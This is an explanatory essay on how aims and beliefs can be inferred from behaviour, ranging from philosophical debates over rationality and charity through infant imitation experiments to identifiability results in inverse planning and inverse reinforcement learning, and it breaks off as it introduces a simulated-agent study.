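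If she were avoiding her creditor, she would still have taken the long road after hearing the radio. To test that explanation, we could wait until he goes abroad. If she continues to take the long road, someone who favours the explanation can say that she hasn't heard about his trip. We can always save a claim about an aim by changing the belief that goes with it. But the new belief has consequences too. If she thinks he is still at home, she will presumably also avoid the café where he has breakfast.

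All of this assumes that she takes the road that is better given her aims and beliefs. If she might just as easily take the worse one, the inequality doesn't follow, and we can't infer anything from her choice about what she wants or believes. If she reliably took the worse one, we should infer the opposite, that *v* + 40*p* is less than 10. So there is a third unknown, how her aims and beliefs lead to what she does, and researchers have since proved theorems about how far choices can reveal goals when this is unknown too. In ordinary life we assume rationality, that people do roughly what makes sense given their beliefs and aims. Philosophers disagree about what kind of assumption this is.

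### Whether people's rationality is an empirical claim

Hempel treats the statement that someone was a rational agent as one of the premises of an explanation, and he thinks it can be false. He noticed that this fits poorly with how we find out what people want. We test whether the driver wants to get home quickly by seeing whether she takes the road she thinks is quickest. If she doesn't, we usually say that we were wrong about her aim or her belief. If we always said this, no behaviour could count as irrational, and her rationality would be a convention of ours rather than a fact about her.

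Hempel answered that we sometimes have good reason to keep the aim and the belief and give up the assumption of rationality. The driver may have read at breakfast that the short road was open again but not thought of it at the junction. She may have forgotten part of what she wanted to do, such as buying milk on the way, or added up the minutes wrongly. We would expect lapses like these if we knew that she was tired or upset. Hempel compared the rational agent to the ideal gas of physics, whose simple laws real gases follow closely in some conditions and not in others.

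But Hempel's longest example shows how easily we can shield the assumption that an agent is rational from contrary evidence. In 1870 Bismarck wanted a war with France, and he edited a telegram from the Prussian king so that the French would take it as an insult. Bismarck's memoirs explain why he wanted war and why he expected the edited text to provoke it, but they don't mention every alternative he must have considered, such as other ways of editing the text. Hempel pointed out that if we infer that Bismarck expected less from the alternatives because he didn't choose them, we are already assuming he was rational. We then can't also use his choice as evidence that he was.

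In 1957 Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tested the assumption more severely in a laboratory experiment. They asked people to choose between gambles in which they could win or lose small sums, depending for example on the roll of a die with unusual markings. The hypothesis was that people maximise expected utility, which means they multiply the value they place on each outcome by the probability they give it, add up the results, and choose the gamble with the highest total.

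The experimenters did not know these values or probabilities in advance, but the philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out how to separate them in the 1920s. Suppose one bet wins a woman a dollar if the first of two markings comes up and loses her a dollar if the second does, and another bet does the reverse. If she would rather win than lose but doesn't mind which bet she has, she must think the two markings equally likely, however much she cares about a dollar. We can then use bets on these markings to compare how much she values different sums, and use those values to work out the probabilities she gives to other events.

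Hempel reports that the choices fitted the hypothesis that people maximise expected utility quite well. The probabilities people acted on generally differed from the true ones, even when they could have known them, and the values they placed on sums of money were not proportional to the sums. People were normally unaware of either. So it is possible to measure someone's beliefs and aims together, at least for simple gambles. The measurements assume the hypothesis, but people could still have gone on to contradict it by making choices that no set of values and probabilities would fit.

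Hauser (1992), in *Act, Aim, and Unscientific Explanation*, denies that the link between aims, beliefs and actions is an empirical law. In his example, a borrower who hasn't repaid a loan can tell the debt collector that he forgot or that he has no money. But he can't say that he intends to repay, knows how to and is able to, and just happens to be one of the rare people who still don't. Hauser concludes that we treat the link as true before any evidence because we use it to hold people responsible.

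This is close to Schumann's view of the man who fails to shoot the tyrant, and it is open to a similar doubt. Debtors have an obvious motive to lie about their intentions, so the collector would be right not to accept the excuse even if it were occasionally true. But Hauser and Hempel disagree less than they appear to. Hauser's link applies only to people who understand what their aim requires, and Hempel's tired driver has lost track of what hers requires. Both could say she still wanted to get home quickly.

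### Charity

Davidson thought we can attribute beliefs and desires to people only if we find them largely rational. Grüne-Yanoff (2008) reports in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* that, for Davidson, an interpreter must interpret the agent as mostly consistent, with mostly true beliefs and mostly intelligible desires, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

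The driver's case shows why Davidson thought charity was not optional. If we let her believe anything at all, such as that the long road leads to Paris or that driving beside a lake cures toothache, then her route fits almost any aim and we cannot tell what she wants. Someone can be wrong about a road only if we can suppose that she is right about much else, such as where she lives and what a car does.

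Charity allows that people make mistakes. Davidson described someone who sees a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and takes it for a similar kind called a yawl. If he has poor eyesight, or if somebody he normally trusts told him the wrong name, his false belief is reasonable and an interpreter should attribute it to him.

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal developed this point in *The Status of Rationality Assumptions in Interpretation and in the Explanation of Action* (1982). He thought that we should attribute to people the beliefs they are likely to have formed, given what they have experienced, rather than try to make them agree with us as much as possible. He also described rationality as a second-order disposition. People are often inconsistent, but they tend to correct this when they notice it. On this view, the tired driver is rational if she takes the short road the next day,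 once somebody has reminded her that it is open. This condition seems easier to check than Davidson's, since we can point out a mistake and see whether the person corrects it.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on in his brain, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He thought that several principles do this together, and that they belong to our ordinary concept of a person. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, which Lewis also called charity, is that Karl should believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived his life and had his evidence.

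The requirement that the driver has good reasons for taking the long road gives us only the inequality. Charity in Lewis's sense gives us separate evidence about *p*, because it requires us to consider what she has seen and heard. We would probably decide this way in practice. If it hasn't rained for a month and nobody has mentioned a closure, it would be odd for her to think there was a 30% chance of one, so she more probably likes the view. If half the town is under water, she more probably took the long road in case of a closure.

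Lewis doubted that two very different interpretations could ever satisfy all the principles perfectly. He wrote that such a case would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this his credo, and it seems more an article of faith than an argument. He accepted that if no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good.

Grüne-Yanoff argues that we can explain an action without charity of any kind. We need only a general rule that leads from the person's attitudes to the action, even if the rule is a bad one. The only restriction is that the rule must not allow every conclusion, because it would then fit all possible behaviour and couldn't explain any of it.

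One of his examples is an experiment in which Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro showed people four cards, marked A, B, 2 and 3. Each card had a letter on one side and a number on the other. The people had to say which cards they needed to turn over to find out whether every card with an A had an even number on its back. Most chose only the A. They should also have chosen the 3, because an A on its back would have broken the rule. We can make their choice intelligible, though not rational, by supposing that they reason from "this is an A" to "there is an even number on the back", but not from "this number is odd" to "there is no A on the back".

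Another example is less convincing. In southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many more mothers breastfed in some regions than in neighbouring ones, and more infants died where fewer mothers breastfed. Grüne-Yanoff argues that women imitated the women around them, even though they could have observed that more children survived elsewhere. But perhaps they wanted healthy children and wrongly believed that the local custom was good for them. This ordinary pair of aim and belief predicts the same figures. Grüne-Yanoff says that the evidence does not support such excuses, but statistics about feeding and deaths could hardly rule this one out.

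Grüne-Yanoff also answers an argument that Davidson based on measurement. We can assign lengths to objects only because "longer than" is transitive, which means that if A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Davidson thought that preferences must be transitive too, or there would be no clear link between what people prefer and what they choose. Grüne-Yanoff replies that Thomas Schwartz had described a way of choosing based on non-transitive preferences in 1972, so we could interpret someone who had them.

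Grüne-Yanoff therefore regards rationality as a useful first guess, which we can give up when other behaviour counts against it. This seems right, but once we allow any regular rule, more explanations fit the driver's route. For example, she may just be following the car in front of her. We would then need to see what she does when that car turns off.

### The intentional stance and rival interpretations

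The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we should judge an interpretation by how well it predicts behaviour. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts or from what it was designed to do. With people, animals and chess computers, it is often easier to take what he called the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way.

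The stance does not require perfect rationality. Grüne-Yanoff notes that Dennett required only that a system's ways of reasoning work most of the time, in the normal situations for which they developed. The system can still make occasional mistakes or malfunction.

Dennett accepted that we could take the intentional stance towards the same person in two different ways, both of which predict her behaviour, but he thought this rarely happens once we know enough about her. He compared interpretation to a crossword, where it is easy to find two words that fit one clue but very hard to construct a whole puzzle with two complete solutions. If two interpretations did survive all the evidence, he thought, there might be no further fact about which one gave the person's real beliefs. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he said this even of interpretations that make somewhat different predictions, if each makes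 some mistakes of its own.

The driver who takes the long road every day is not a case of this kind. Two explanations fit everything she has done, but they predict different choices if she learned that the short road was open. If she has a settled tendency to choose one road or the other in that situation, there is a fact about her that we haven't discovered. So Dennett's claim is plausible only if the evidence includes what she would do in situations that never arise.

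Philosophers who are realists about beliefs argue that a system's internal workings can decide between interpretations that its behaviour leaves open. Imagine two route-planning programs, neither of which accepts news about closures. One has a map that marks some short roads as closed, and it looks for the fastest route. The other has a map that marks those roads as open, and it prefers roads beside lakes. If every road marked closed has a lakeside alternative, and no other road runs beside a lake, the two programs could give the same answer to every request. An engineer who inspected their internals could still tell which one had the wrong information and which one had the unusual preference.

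We could also build a third program that contains no map and no preferences, only a table with a route for every pair of places. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that similarly holds conversations by looking up replies its programmers have stored. He argued that it would have no intelligence, however sensible its replies were. On this view, we would be wrong to say that the third program thinks the short road is closed, even though saying so would help us predict its answers.

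Dennett describes a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. Knowing this was useful when playing against the program, but no line of its code contained such an instruction. The tendency came from many other instructions working together. If beliefs can be like this, we may look inside a system and find nothing that corresponds to the belief we wanted to check.

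The realist seems to be right about the two programs, because each stores its information separately from its preferences. It is much less clear that human brains do, and philosophers now dispute whether language models have beliefs and aims at all. Looking inside a system gives us more evidence, but we would still have to work out which parts store information and which store preferences by seeing how each part affects behaviour.

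### What choices reveal about preferences

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by defining preferences in terms of choices. In the approach Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a person who takes one thing when she could have had another reveals that she prefers what she took. The theory also requires her to be consistent. If she takes an apple when she could have had a pear, she shouldn't take the pear on another occasion when the apple is available.

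We can infer what a person prefers from her choice only if we know what she thinks her options are. If a driver thinks the short road is closed, her taking the long road doesn't show that she would still prefer it if the short road were open.

The economist Amartya Sen showed that it can be hard to infer a person's aims from his choices even when he has no false beliefs. A dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing takes nothing, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. By the economists' rule this is inconsistent, since he chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. His choices make sense, though, because he would like an apple but thinks it is rude to take the last one.

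We can make his choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. But we know to do this only because we understand his manners. If we could redescribe the options whenever someone seemed inconsistent, no choice could break the rule.

### Infants who copy an odd way of switching on a lamp

Infants have to make sense of adults without knowing much about their manners or beliefs. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants do this with a simple version of the rationality assumption, expecting people to reach their goals by the most efficient means the situation allows. On this theory, an infant who knows any two of the goal, the action and the obstacles can infer the third. The infant doesn't have to think about beliefs, which made the driver's behaviour so hard to interpret.

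The best-known test of this idea used a lamp that lights up when someone presses it. In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had shown that about two thirds of 14-month-olds who saw an adult press such a lamp with her forehead did the same a week later. This is surprising if infants care about efficiency, because using a hand is much easier.

In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2002), Gergely, Bekkering and Király suggested that the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free and inferred that using her head must have some advantage. To test this, they had an adult pretend to be cold and put on a blanket. For 13 infants, she left it hanging loosely, with her hands free. For the other 14, she held it around her with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with only 21% of those who had seen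 her hands occupied.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. In *Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues had an adult move a toy animal to its destination in a particular way, with or without a barrier blocking a more direct route. Their results also fitted the theory. *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) describes an experiment in which dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw, though dogs prefer to use their mouths. The observers used their paws too if the other dog's mouth had been free, but used their mouths if it had been carrying a ball.

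However, Király, Csibra and Gergely acknowledge in *Beyond rational imitation* that the original explanation has a weakness, because its appeal to rationality is impossible to refute. All the infants in the 2002 study also used their hands to light the lamp, so they already knew an easier way to do it. The researchers took not copying the head touch as a sign that infants valued efficiency, and copying it as a sign that they assumed some hidden reason for it.

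Their new explanation is that infants think the adult is teaching them something. If she looks at them, speaks to them and then uses her head for no obvious reason, they conclude that this is how one is supposed to use the lamp. In a new experiment with 69 infants, whether the adult's hands were free affected copying when she had addressed the infant, but made no clear difference when the infant had merely watched her from across the room. In a further experiment, infants rarely copied the head movement if the lamp did not light up, but many still copied it a week later when the adult was no longer there. This suggests they weren't copying her just to please her.

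In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) offer the simpler explanation that an adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange, which distracts infants from what she does with her head. They first obtained nearly the same result as the 2002 study. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and four of 14 when she was holding the blanket. But when she had first worn the blanket for five minutes while playing with the infant, 11 of 15 copied her, although her hands were still occupied. If infants were reasoning about her hands, few should have copied her.

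The other half of their evidence is weaker. They tried to distract infants by putting red smiley faces on the table while the adult's hands were free. Eight of 15 infants copied her, which is not significantly different from either of the original conditions. Király and colleagues also point out that the adult in their own experiment wore the same blanket whether or not she addressed the infant, so distraction does not easily explain why addressing the infant made a difference.

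Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed that infants copy movements that match what their own bodies can do. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with her head has to rest her hands on the table, as the adult did when her hands were free. Infants also often copied the adult when she rested her hands on the table with a ball in each, even though her hands were occupied. But this account doesn't explain why infants copied the adult whose blanket they had got used to, since her hands were not on the table. Nor does it explain why, of the 28 infants who copied the head touch in Király and colleagues' first experiment, only three began by using their foreheads, while ten used their mouths. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) argues that Paulus and colleagues' results can also be explained in other ways.

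The effect may not even be reliable. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 infants, and about 46% copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. In Király and colleagues' study, 65% copied it when her hands were visible and 24% when they were covered. But the adult in the 2017 study did not shiver or say that she was cold. Perhaps the infants saw no reason for the blanket, and so did not think that it prevented her from using her hands. Or perhaps the shivering and talking in the earlier studies made the blanket more distracting. Heimann and colleagues did not compare demonstrations with and without the shivering, so their result fits both explanations.

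## Calculating goals from observed choices, and the limits of doing so

To explain why an infant copied a head touch, or why a driver took the long road, we have to weigh several explanations against each other. Psychologists and computer scientists do this with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. For each possible aim, they multiply the probability they assigned to it before seeing the agent act by the probability that an agent with that aim would act as this one did. They then scale the products to add up to one, and the result for each aim is its probability given what the agent did.

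Suppose the man at the window is either a glazier, the owner of the house who has locked himself out, or a burglar. Based on the street and the time of day, the watcher gives these probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The man then cuts a small hole beside the latch. A glazier would seldom do that, since he has come to replace the whole pane, so the watcher gives the cut a probability of 0.05 if the man is a glazier, 0.5 if he is the owner and 0.8 if he is a burglar. The watcher multiplies each of these by the matching earlier probability to get 0.03, 0.15 and 0.08, then divides each result by their total of 0.26 to get the probabilities after the cut. The watcher then remembers that the man had first looked up and down the street, which burglars do more than the others, and updates the probabilities in the same way.

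| | At first | Chance of cutting by the latch | After the cut | Chance of looking round | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glazier | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Locked-out owner | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Burglar | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

(The columns of results don't add up to exactly one because of rounding. The second step also assumes that burglars who look round are no more likely to cut by the latch than burglars who don't, and the same for glaziers and owners.) The hole fits a burglar best, but an owner remains the most likely explanation because the watcher initially thought an owner three times as likely as a burglar.

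The calculation also depends on what the watcher assumes about the man's beliefs. An owner will cut a hole in his own window only if he thinks there is no easier way in. The figure of 0.5 might come from supposing that 60% of locked-out owners think this and 80% of those cut the glass, while the other 40% believe a neighbour has a spare key and only 5% of those cut it. If the watcher then learns that the owner of this house knows his neighbour has a key, the 0.5 becomes 0.05. The man's behaviour is the same, but the probability that he is a burglar rises from 0.59 to 0.87.

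### Inverse planning

The watcher made up the probability of each act, whereas Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, calculated these probabilities from a model of how an agent plans actions to achieve a goal. Inverse planning reverses that process by inferring the goal from the actions. In their model, an agent moves through a maze, and each step carries a small penalty until it reaches its goal, so the shortest route is best. The agent chooses its actions according to a formula called softmax, which makes better actions more likely but still allows worse ones. One number in the formula sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. This is a version of the philosophers' rationality assumption that allows for mistakes.

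To test whether people reason like this, the researchers showed 16 people short animations of a dot crossing a room with three possible goals and a wall in the middle, which in some versions had a gap. They said the dot was an intelligent alien, paused the animation at various points, and asked how likely each goal was. People's ratings depended on what the dot could have done but didn't. When it went round a solid wall, they thought it about equally likely to be heading for goal A or goal B. When it went round a wall with a gap, they thought B much less likely, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

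The best version of the model, which allowed the alien to change its mind about where to go, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a much cruder rule, that the alien's goal is whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two gave similar answers in most animations, and the crude rule failed mainly when the last few steps were ambiguous and only the earlier path revealed the goal. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming at earlier. The model reached 0.95 and the crude rule 0.91. These differences were statistically significant, though small.

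The third experiment distinguished between the models more clearly. In it, 23 people saw one or more complete journeys and were asked which route the alien would take from a new starting point. If an alien had gone out of its way to pass through the same spot from several different places, people expected it to go there again. A model that allowed for one stop on the way to the final goal had a correlation of 0.96 with their answers, while a model with only a final goal had a correlation of about zero.

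Baker and colleagues point out that we could explain any path perfectly by supposing enough stops along it. For example, we could explain a man's unsteady walk home by supposing that he wanted to visit each paving stone he stepped on. Bayes' rule gives such explanations less weight because more complicated goals start out less probable. If a stop could be at any of 136 squares, and the watcher considers them equally likely, each square starts with a probability below 1%. A single small detour isn't enough evidence to overcome that low probability, but several large detours through the same square may be.

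The dots had no goals, so the high correlations show that people attribute goals in roughly this way, not that the goals they attribute are correct. The researchers also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so its beliefs matched the facts. They say the method could be extended to unknown beliefs, but these experiments didn't test that. If the alien had gone round the wall because it hadn't noticed the gap, both the model and the people would have got its goal wrong.

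### Many rewards for one way of behaving

Inverse planning in a maze chooses from a limited set of goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambitious and tries to work out how much the agent values everything it might do. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number for each action in each situation, or "state", and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave early methods and noticed that many reward functions would fit the same policy.

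The simplest example is a reward function that gives every action the same number. An agent with that reward has no reason to prefer any action, so anything it does is optimal. Ng and Russell avoided such answers by choosing the reward function for which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to get a single answer, but the agent's behaviour gives us no reason to think that the chosen function is its actual reward.

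This matters if we want to predict what the agent will do when its surroundings change, but not if we only want to copy its behaviour in its present surroundings. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of economic forecasting. People's habits depend on current policies, so a forecaster who knows only their habits can't predict what they will do under a new policy.

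Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. They assumed an agent that follows the softmax formula, so that even its worst actions have some chance of happening. They also gave the observer unlimited data, so that the observer knows how often the agent chooses each action in each state. The agent discounts the future by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and λ sets how random its choices are. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, then we can pick any numbers v(s) we like, one for each state, and the reward function

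f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a may lead to)

will produce exactly that policy. The number v(s) is how well the agent can expect to do from that state onwards. The policy tells us nothing directly about these numbers.

Suppose a man decides every hour whether to stay where he is or move between home and the gym, and a reward an hour from now is worth 0.9 of the same reward now. Given any reward function that fits his behaviour, we can subtract 9 from the reward for setting out to the gym, add 10 to the reward for leaving it, and add 1 for every hour he chooses to stay there, and the new function will fit equally well. If he leaves an hour after setting out, the extra 10 is worth 9 to him as he sets out, which cancels the penalty. If he stays one more hour first, he gets an extra 1 and then the 10, which are worth 0.9 and 8.1 as he sets out and again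 add up to 9. The changes cancel out however long he stays, so we can't tell from watching him whether he dreads going to the gym and is delighted to leave.

We have too few observations to determine the rewards. The man has two choices in each of two places, which makes four rewards. But we observe only two independent probabilities, because the chances of staying and of going add up to one in each place. In general, with *n* states and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards and *n*(*k* − 1) independent observations, so *n* numbers remain undetermined.

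More data of the same kind doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the result for any amount of data about one expert's behaviour, and traces part of it to econometric work from 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions. It also allows for another gap in what we can learn, because changing the rewards in situations the agent has no chance of reaching doesn't affect its behaviour.

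### Watching the agent in different circumstances

Suppose the man at the gym becomes less patient, and a reward an hour from now is worth only half as much to him. With the altered rewards, he still loses 9 by setting out, but the 10 he gets for leaving is now worth only 5 to him when he sets out. He will go less often than with the original rewards. The two reward functions now predict different behaviour, so we can find out which one fits.

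Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general. If two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or sufficiently different environments, we can work out the reward function from their policies, except for an added constant. The constant doesn't matter, because adding 5 to every reward, for example, changes no choice. For the man at the gym, the second environment might have a bus that breaks down half the time and brings him home again. With the altered rewards, he would lose 9 on every attempt but get the benefit of leaving the gym only half as often.

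The requirement that the two environments be "sufficiently different" matters because, if they are nearly the same, a small error in our estimate of how often the agent does something can become a large error in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two and for three environments, and for experts who differ only in how they discount the future.

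What we can learn also depends on the environments we choose. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A program that learns the reward in the first grid can use it in both, but one that learns it in the second may fail in the first, because the choices available in the second don't reveal part of the reward. In the same way, we learned less from a year of watching the driver on the long road than from the one day when she heard that the short road was open.

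Some researchers look for a useful reward function rather than the exact true one. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observing experts in suitably varied environments can guarantee a reward function that works in new ones, even if it isn't fully identified. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that would lead a player to respond to others in roughly the same way as the true one would. This can be impossible if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies, because they haven't seen how the player responds to any others.

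Other papers add assumptions about the reward function. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that it has a simple structure, for instance that it is zero nearly everywhere. This may be reasonable for a robot rewarded only for delivering a parcel, but it is harder to justify for a person, who may care a little about almost everything on the way.

All these methods require a model of how the agent gets from rewards to actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats this as a separate difficulty, because the relationship between what people want and what they do is very complicated and a model of it will usually be wrong. Suppose a woman eats a biscuit at her desk nine days out of ten and regrets it every evening. The softmax formula treats lapses as random and less frequent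 than the preferred choice, so with λ set to 1 it implies that eating the biscuit is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more to her than leaving it. A friend might say instead that she would rather not eat biscuits but is bad at resisting them.

### When we don't know how rational the agent is

The friend has changed both what the woman wants and how well she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what we can infer if both are unknown. In their terms, a planner turns a reward function into a policy, which determines how the agent behaves. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, bias and confusion. An explanation of someone's behaviour is then a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

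They prove, in one line, that any reward function whatever can explain any behaviour. We only need a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. So if a man plays chess against his daughter and loses every game, at least three explanations fit:

- He wants to win, and his play is whatever his limited skill makes of that aim.
- He wants to lose, and he chooses his moves by the same process with the aim reversed, so that he plays exactly as if he wanted to win.
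- He doesn't care about anything, and these are just the moves he makes.

In the second explanation, we have reversed both the man's aim and the way he pursues it, so he makes the same move as the first man in every position. He differs from a kind father who loses on purpose, because that father would play differently if he thought his daughter was about to blunder. In general, an agent that maximises a reward R behaves exactly like an agent that minimises −R.

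Watching an agent in more environments doesn't distinguish a maximiser of R from a minimiser of −R. If we made the man at the gym less patient or his bus less reliable, either kind of agent would change its habits in the same way. Cao and colleagues rule out the minimiser only because they assume from the start that the agent is a maximiser.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations wouldn't lead us to the right one, even though the second and third seem absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe the planner and the reward. If a planner and reward fit the man's play, applying the planner to the reward gives a full description of how he plays, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest such description. The explanation "he does this, whatever he wants" is only a few words longer than that description,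 so indifference is one of the simplest explanations available. Turning "he wants to win" into its reverse takes only two minus signs, so those two explanations are about equally simple.

The explanation we would accept is probably longer than these, because it has to specify where the chess player's moves fall short of what he wants, and people's mistakes are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the acceptable explanation is longer, but offer this as a conjecture and do not prove it. The claim that the other explanations are short also depends on the choice of programming language, since that affects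 a program's length. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation of the chess player is a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation.

All three explanations predict the same next move, so the differences between them don't matter for predicting it, but they do matter to somebody who wants to help the man. A friend who accepts the first explanation will teach him openings, and a friend who accepts the second will try to make him lose faster. Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that would learn what people want and then act on it. They cite a theorem that if such a machine has no information about the reward, then whatever it does, it will do at least half as badly as it possibly could according to some reward function.

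People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, though, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observing behaviour alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and suggest giving machines some of them. For example, researchers have assumed that people may have particular weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated the strength of the weakness along with the person's preferences. Researchers can also study how someone plans in tasks where the aim is already known, and assume that the person plans the same way in other tasks.

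This conclusion seems right, and it is less sceptical than the theorem may sound. The theorem applies to an observer who knows everything the man would do and assumes nothing else about him, and nobody is in that position. We know that the chess player learned the game by trying to win it, and that people who consistently acted against all their aims would not have lived long enough to have children. It is hard to say how much of this knowledge applies to an agent with a very different history.

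### Predicting an agent whose aim we know

The designers of an AI system usually know what they trained it to achieve, but they may not be able to predict what it will do in a new situation, because they don't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt worked out how much designers can learn from a system's behaviour in training in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

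They make three main assumptions. First, the system acts on an internal model of how the world works and chooses whatever is best on average according to that model. Second, the observer can see how well each decision turns out by the system's own standard. Third, the system is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about what each decision would lead to in the training environment. This setup is nearly the opposite of the maze experiments, where the researchers knew the alien's beliefs and had to infer its goal.

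Their example is an AI system that chooses between an old treatment and a new one. The outcome also depends on whether a patient's blood pressure is at the better or the worse of two levels. During training, 40% of patients are at the better level. These patients all recover on the new treatment, and half of them recover on the old one. Some doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at the better level. Which treatment will it choose?

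We can't conclude that it would be the new one, though that looks like the natural guess. The other 60% of patients had worse blood pressure during training, so nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is better. They may differ from the rest in some other way, such as fitness. The system must have some belief about them, but we can't infer it from its behaviour in training.

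We can work out the extremes. Suppose the system believes that, once these patients have better blood pressure, all of them would recover on the old treatment and none on the new one. It then expects 40% of patients to recover on the new treatment and 80% on the old one (half of the 40%, plus the other 60%), so it believes the new treatment is worse by 0.4. If it believes the reverse, it expects everyone to recover on the new treatment and only 20% on the old one, which makes the old treatment worse by 0.8. Bellot and colleagues report these bounds as −0.4 and −0.8. If we knew nothing, both would be −1, so the observed behaviour narrows the bounds, but not enough to rule out either treatment.

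Their main theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a choice. In a simple case like this, we can rule out the old treatment only if it would look worse even to a system that believed it cures everyone whose response nobody has seen, and that the new one cures none of them. Suppose that 80% of patients had the better blood pressure in training, with the same recovery rates. The new treatment would then cure at least 80% of all patients and the old one at most 60%, so the system can't prefer the old one, whatever it believes about the other patients. With these recovery rates, we can predict its choice if more than two thirds of patients had the better blood pressure.

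The condition is also necessary. If it fails, there are always two possible internal models that fit all the training data but lead the system to choose different treatments. Bellot and colleagues construct such a pair for the medical example. One model implies that 80% of patients would recover on the new treatment and 20% on the old, and the other implies 40% and 80%.

Observing the system in several environments can narrow the bounds, as it can for rewards. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, not how, we can't rule out any decision, however much data we have. The theorem also leaves some of the system's beliefs entirely open. We can't tell from its behaviour, for instance, whether it believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group, which is one definition of fairness. We can learn a little more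 about whether it believes that a patient would have been better off with the other treatment.

The assumptions are strong, and weakening them makes prediction harder. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the bounds in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If it has learned to aim at something that only resembles health, and that is present in at least 90% of the patients who recover, they become −0.64 and −0.82. If an observer knows nothing about how the system's real aim relates to health, the bounds return to −1 and the observer can't use the theorem to predict anything.

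The bounds describe what is possible but not how probable it is, so they don't show that the medical system is equally likely to choose either treatment. A doctor might think it far-fetched that a treatment that cured every patient already at the better level would cure none of those the drug had brought to it. If the system learned from similar evidence, it may well consider this unlikely too, but that is an extra assumption about how it learns, like the watcher's first guess about who stands at windows with a glass cutter.

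### Agents with known aims

Theorems can show that some explanations of behaviour are impossible to tell apart, but not how often this happens in practice. Measuring that requires knowing the agent's true aims, which nobody does when the agent is a person. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) therefore used simulated agents and assigned the aims themselves. They told a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (to gain wealth, stay safe, explore, or finish quickly) and one of the nine moral outlooks from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which run from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil", making 36 profiles in all.

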